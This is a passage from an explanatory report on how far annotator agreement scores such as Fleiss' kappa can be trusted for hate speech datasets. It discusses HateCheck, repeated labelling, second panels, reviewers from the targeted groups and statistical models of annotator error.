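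Other errors were specific to one model or one prompt. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 flagged 29 percentage points more than the crowd when it answered the overall question, but less than one point more when it answered the two narrower ones. With the same two questions, Qwen3.5 still flagged 16 points more than the crowd. So different models don't always make the same errors, and a badly worded prompt can cause shared errors, as a badly written guideline does among people. Each version labelled every comment only once, so the study can't show how much repeated runs would vary.

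The crowd's majority label may also be wrong, especially on contested topics. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that experts would need to judge the disputed topics to separate the models' errors from the crowd's.

### When agreement deserves trust

Agreement between people who work separately does make a label more likely to be right, if each of them is right more than half the time on texts of that kind. The TikTok study has some of the best evidence for this. An expert labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and matched their majority on 88.3% of the comments and on 96.3% of those where the crowd workers were unanimous.

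The kappas also fit the pattern for independent errors. Pairs of crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47, so by the square rule each worker should have had a kappa of about 0.69 with a faultless expert. The real expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65. Waseem's amateurs did much worse overall, but on the tweets where they all agreed, their kappa with the experts was 0.70. If the experts used the labels on those tweets in about the same proportions, they still rejected roughly 8% of the unanimous labels.

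Comparing a crowd's labels with an expert's can't reveal a mistake that both make. In the TikTok study, everyone judged the comments without the videos they responded to, and the six crowd workers were mostly White and all lived in Germany. Agreement is stronger evidence that labels are right when annotators differ in background, because there are fewer reasons they might all make the same mistake. Training makes individual mistakes rarer, but if the trainer has misunderstood something, everyone learns the same misunderstanding.

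Several features of HateCheck's procedure reduce the risk of shared error. Its sentences stand alone, so no missing conversation can change their meaning. HateCheck also leaves out contested subjects, which keeps the suite close to the top row of the table of accuracies, where agreement is most reliable. Most of the 21 people interviewed about what to test had been targets of online hate, and they came from a variety of ethnic and cultural backgrounds. Finally, HateCheck rotated the annotators and fixed the gold labels in advance.

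The annotators also can't have shared the obvious error of labelling every slur or hateful phrase as hate speech, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Röttger and colleagues built each non-hateful case as a direct contrast to a hateful one, with as few changes as possible. For example, "I love [GROUP]" is the counterpart of "I hate [GROUP]". Annotators who made this error would have rejected the gold labels of more than 500 cases, including the negated threats, the criticism that quotes hate speech, and the reclaimed slurs. Only 22 cases in the whole suite failed the four-out-of-five check.

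These features give little protection against the authors' own mistakes. The authors trained all ten annotators and stayed in touch with them over a messaging service during the work. If the authors misread a kind of sentence, they could have taught the annotators the same misreading, which would have raised both kappa and the match with the gold labels.

Agreement on a wrong label seems most possible for the reclaimed slurs. The released suite has 81 such cases, covering five slurs. Its creators had checked them informally with contacts from the groups concerned, but judging whether a sentence could be friendly is easier than judging what a stranger meant by a real post. Nineteen of the cases use a slur that some Black people have reclaimed. Going by the annotators' ethnic backgrounds, at most one of the ten could have been Black.

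## Checks that test what agreement leaves out

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement within one group of annotators who answered one question about each post once. To find out whether they all missed the same thing, or would answer differently a month later, researchers need to collect more labels or look more closely at the ones they have.

### Publishing every annotator's labels

The easiest check uses labels that already exist. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compares how much detail dataset creators give. Founta and colleagues published one label per tweet, Davidson and colleagues published the votes for each label, and the Gab Hate Corpus includes each annotator's labels but not their names. A few datasets also describe the annotators' backgrounds.

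Individual labels show whose judgement the majority vote leaves out. In a dataset where 82 people labelled emotions in text, 27 of them had a Cohen's kappa below 0.3 with the majority on disgust. In a sentiment dataset, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37. That gap is small compared with the differences within each group, but it can't be measured from the majority labels alone.

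Most hate speech datasets don't allow this comparison. In the survey *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), 78 datasets, more than half of those covered, report nothing about annotators' demographics. Only six report sexual orientation.

Researchers can also measure agreement separately for each label. In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling* (Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues, 2022), two annotators labelled each of more than 180,000 comments and tweets in three languages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 on the English comments. When one annotator chose "acceptable", the other did too 82% of the time, compared with 55% for "violent" and 32% for "inappropriate".

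An overall agreement score can hide low agreement on one type of text. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes a study in which four people rated how well a computer character's replies fitted a conversation. Alpha was 0.786 overall, 0.794 for direct answers and 0.097 for evasive ones, which made up half the data. The raters agreed that evasive replies were generally worse, which kept the overall score high, but they barely agreed on how the evasive replies compared with one another.

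A small weak spot can be even harder to see. HateCheck's released suite has 81 reclaimed slur cases. If its annotators had labelled that many cases by coin toss, its kappa would still have been about 0.91. The four-out-of-five check rules this out, because most cases labelled that way would have failed it.

Calculating kappa separately for each of HateCheck's 29 tests would not work, though. Every case in a test has the same gold label, so chance agreement within a test is close to 1, and annotators who made only rare, independent mistakes would score about zero. Artstein reports that researchers studying head nods and smiles in video avoided this problem by scoring each clip using chance agreement for the whole collection. With HateCheck's overall chance agreement of 0.566, a test on which 90% of pairs agreed would score 0.77, and one on which 99% agreed would score 0.98.

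None of these breakdowns can expose a mistake that all the annotators make, because agreement will be high in every part. Scores for groups of annotators also need enough people in each group. Two of HateCheck's ten annotators identified as Middle Eastern, so a score for them would describe two individuals, and a detailed profile might reveal who they are.

### Asking the same people again

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested whether people give the same text the same label twice. They recruited 30 crowd workers who spoke German as a first language and English as a second. Using a brief definition and two examples, each worker labelled 96 short texts, half in each language, as hateful or not. Two to eight weeks later, the workers labelled the same texts again. Half of the texts were now in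 the other language, because people may find offensive words weaker in a second language.

Each round included four HateCheck sentences as attention checks. Of the 28 people who finished, 22 matched HateCheck's gold labels on all eight, and the main results cover only these 22.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Different annotators | 64.2% | 0.28 (Fleiss) |
| Same annotator, both rounds | 74.5% | 0.49 (Cohen) |
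| Same annotator, same language | 72.3% | 0.44 (Cohen) |
| Same annotator, other language | 76.9% | 0.53 (Cohen) |
| Majority label, both rounds | 88.4% | 0.77 (Cohen) |

Changing the language did not make people less consistent, contrary to the researchers' expectation about second languages. But people changed their answer on about one text in four, and even the majority answer of 22 people changed on about one in nine.

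These figures also help explain the disagreement between annotators. If everyone had the same settled view of each text and departed from it as often as these people departed from their own earlier answers, two annotators would disagree on about 25% of texts. They disagreed on 36%, so roughly seven-tenths of the disagreement could come from inconsistency, without any difference in values. Kralj Novak and colleagues found this share to be smaller in their Slovenian tweets, where annotators changed their own label on 12% of repeated tweets and disagreed with each other on 21%.

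Repeating the task can therefore separate texts that confuse people from texts that divide them. If annotators contradict each other but stick to their own answers, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the text is probably unclear. Across the 96 texts, annotators' agreement with each other and their agreement with themselves had a correlation of 0.62, so the two often go together.

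Measuring self-agreement has several weaknesses. People who repeat a task too soon may remember their answers, and some drop out before the second round. One of the 22 annotators gave the same answer only 20% of the time, which is much worse than coin-tossing and hard to explain in someone who passed every attention check. Most importantly, a person who misunderstands a phrase will probably misunderstand it again, so high self-agreement doesn't make a label correct. Attention checks can also hide disagreement, because someone who honestly thinks a HateCheck sentence has the wrong label would look inattentive.

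### A second panel

A new panel shows whether a score depends on the people who happened to do the work. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose a way to measure this. Both panels label the same texts, and the researcher compares pairs made up of one annotator from each panel:

cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between panels / disagreement expected by chance between panels)

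Chance depends on how often each panel uses each label. Cross-kappa will be low if either panel is inconsistent, so Wong and colleagues also divide it by a figure based on the agreement within each panel:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa of panel 1 × kappa of panel 2)

A value near 1 means the panels agree about as well as their own consistency allows. Wong and colleagues applied the method to four million judgements that crowd workers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur made about facial expressions in videos.

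| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Workers in each city agreed reasonably well among themselves about contentment, but no better than chance with workers in the other city. A researcher who had hired workers in only one city would not have noticed this disagreement.

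The ten comments used earlier to calculate a kappa of 0.72 show how this could happen with hate speech. Suppose a second panel of five gives the same labels, except that all five members call comment 1 harmless and comment 10 hateful. The second panel's kappa is also 0.72, but the cross-kappa is 0.37 and the normalised value is 0.51.

The bilingual study made this kind of comparison, using texts from a 2017 dataset whose creators had reported almost perfect agreement between two annotators. The new panel saw the same definition, but its majority label matched the original label on only 71.7% of texts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Translation explains little of the disagreement, since kappa was only 0.48 on the English versions.

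*Explain the Flag* (2026) also found generally low agreement when its annotators relabelled existing datasets, especially in French. It attributes this partly to the older datasets' different definitions. If both the annotators and the definition change, a low score can't show which change caused it. A second panel is therefore most informative when it uses the original instructions word for word.

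Even then, cross-kappa doesn't show which panel is right, and both panels can miss the same things. Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted annotators, such as experts, relabel a random part of a crowdsourced dataset. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the experts do, Wong and colleagues suspect collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the task.

### Review by targeted groups or experts

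The most direct way to look for an error shared by outsiders is to ask people who might recognise it. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. Three members of the group concerned and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. The posts were machine-written statements, many with an invented conversation around them.

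Insiders and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of posts. By a rough calculation that treats the ratings as a continuous scale, two panels of three drawn from the same population would also differ on about 25% to 30% of posts. The expected difference is this large because three people are a small panel and agreement among annotators was low, with alphas from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women.

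The direction of the differences is better evidence, because random noise would not consistently push the ratings one way. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. A project without insiders could therefore overstate the harm of posts about some groups and miss it for others.

Few projects can afford three insiders for every text, but a sample can be enough. The most important texts to sample are those on which the original annotators were unanimous, because discussions of disputed cases leave them out. If 10% of the unanimous labels are wrong by the reviewers' standard, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong label. If reviewers check 300 and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reviewers should label the texts without seeing the existing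 labels, which might influence them.

Who should review depends on what the labels are for. A lawyer or a platform's policy specialist suits labels that follow a rule, while members of the targeted group suit labels meant to capture how a post affects them. One reviewer from a group can point out a meaning that everyone else missed, but can't speak for the whole group, whose members may disagree as strongly as they did about reclaimed slurs. Group members who review also have to read abuse aimed at them.

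### Models that estimate each annotator's errors

In 1979, Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. Their example was patient records compiled by different doctors. Applied to hate speech, the method treats the correct label of each text as unknown and works in rounds:

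1. Make a first guess at every label, for example by majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each label is, and how often each annotator mistakes one label for another.
3. Use those estimates to calculate a new probability for each text's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overturn a majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a numerical example, which the table restates in terms of hate speech. In the example, 20% of texts are hateful.

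| Annotator | Calls hateful texts "hateful" | Calls harmless texts "hateful" | Label for this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | hateful |
| B | 65% | 30% | hateful |
| C | 90% | 20% | non-hateful |

If the text is hateful, the probability of this pattern is 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10. Multiplying by the 20% share of hateful texts gives 0.010. If the text is harmless, the probability is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, and multiplying by the 80% share of harmless texts gives 0.077. The text therefore has an 89% probability of being harmless, although two of the three annotators called it hateful. A and B raise so many false alarms that their votes are weak evidence of hate speech.

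Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers labelling each sentence. Trained annotators had alphas below 0.5 for 20 of the words. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the model's labels had a probability above 99%, and each label cost less than half as much as a trained annotator's. A larger group can therefore produce confident labels even when agreement in a small trained group is low. Artstein cautions that the method needs many labels per text, so it suits tasks that people can do with little training.

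As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the model assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the correct label is known. Its confidence depends on this assumption, which shared errors violate. The two imaginary datasets with a kappa of 0.92, one with almost no wrong gold labels and one with 10% wrong, contain the same patterns of labels, so the model would return the same estimates for both and would be almost certain about most of the wrong labels.

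The model also assumes that each text has one correct label. If one annotator belongs to a targeted group and often recognises hostility that four others miss, the model will usually estimate a high false-positive rate for that annotator and give their labels less weight.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus (2020) using a model that adjusts for how strict each annotator is. According to *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), annotators answered ten graded questions about each comment, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from supportive replies to genocidal speech. The adjustment treats strictness as a difference between people rather than a mistake, but labels alone can't show whether the whole group was too strict.

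### Testing a second property of the text

Annotators may agree on whether a text is hateful and still disagree about something else that the dataset depends on. In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 write new test cases for most of HateCheck's functional tests, because they found HateCheck's sentences simplistic. For each of 951 messages from this set, three crowd workers judged whether it was hateful and three judged whether it fitted the test it was written for.

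| Question | Fleiss' kappa | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message hateful? | 0.63 | 72.3% |
| Does it fit its test? | 0.05 | 49.3% |

By these figures, about 23% of the answers to the second question were "no". When one worker said a message didn't fit, another said the same only about 27% of the time, barely more than the 23% expected by chance.

The second question matters because a message can have the right label and still be useless as a test. For the reclaimed slurs test, the model wrote a non-hateful sentence in which someone is proud to be trans. The sentence contains no slur, so it can't test how software handles slurs. For the test on abuse of groups without protected status, the model wrote a call to eradicate heterosexual people. The suite counted it as non-hateful, although HateCheck's definition protects sexual orientation.

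The messages may still be good even if the score on the second question is low. Jin and colleagues suspect that workers paid by the task did not read the explanations of the tests carefully. They also asked a doctoral student who knew the subject to judge the messages. He found that 83.3% fitted, compared with 76.8% by the workers' majority vote, but he was the only expert, and nobody measured how far a second would agree with him.

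*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares agreement on labels with agreement on the words that justify them. Two experts labeled Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, with an alpha of 0.75 for whether a comment was offensive and 0.62 for which words made it so. The experts therefore sometimes chose the same label for different reasons, which matters if software is supposed to explain its decisions.

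In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) ask native speakers of six languages what a Reddit comment implies, about whom, and what attitude its author takes to the implied claim. They conclude that many apparent disagreements came from different but defensible readings of the same comment. But annotators answer the later questions only for comments they consider potentially toxic, so there are fewer answers to compare and agreement is harder to calculate.

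### Reading "Fleiss' kappa was 0.93, indicating almost perfect agreement"

This sentence can describe very different projects, so the reader needs other facts from the paper to interpret it. The table lists them, with the details for HateCheck.

| What to look for | HateCheck | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| How many annotators, and how the researchers found them | ten, all with experience of hate speech data; five labels per case | the score applies to people like these |
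| Instructions | a written definition, 100 practice cases and individual feedback | another team would need the same training to reproduce the score |
| Prevalence | 68.2% hateful | the same error rate would give a much lower kappa if hate were rare |
| How the researchers chose the texts | they wrote them, and left out contested subjects such as humour | clear texts raise agreement |
| Whether the score came before or after removal and discussion | before removal, from independent labels | removal or discussion can raise a score to 1 |
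| Interval | about 0.91 to 0.95 at its widest, estimated from published figures | a small study could have the same score by luck |

The row on choosing texts is easy to overlook when the texts are real posts. *AfriHate* links its highest agreement scores, for languages such as Kinyarwanda and Twi, to collecting only tweets that already looked abusive or hateful.

Another paper could contain the same sentence even though its two authors wrote the guidelines together, labelled 200 posts that they found by searching for [SLUR], and dropped the posts they couldn't settle before calculating kappa. The interval, from about 0.88 to 0.98, would look reassuring, but the two authors had already discussed what they meant by hate speech, and the remaining posts were the ones they agreed about. If the paper left out these details, readers couldn't tell this project from HateCheck.

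For HateCheck, a more informative version would be: "We wrote 3,901 short sentences, 68% of them hateful. We trained ten experienced annotators on our definition for a week, and five of them independently labelled each sentence. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93 before we removed any cases."
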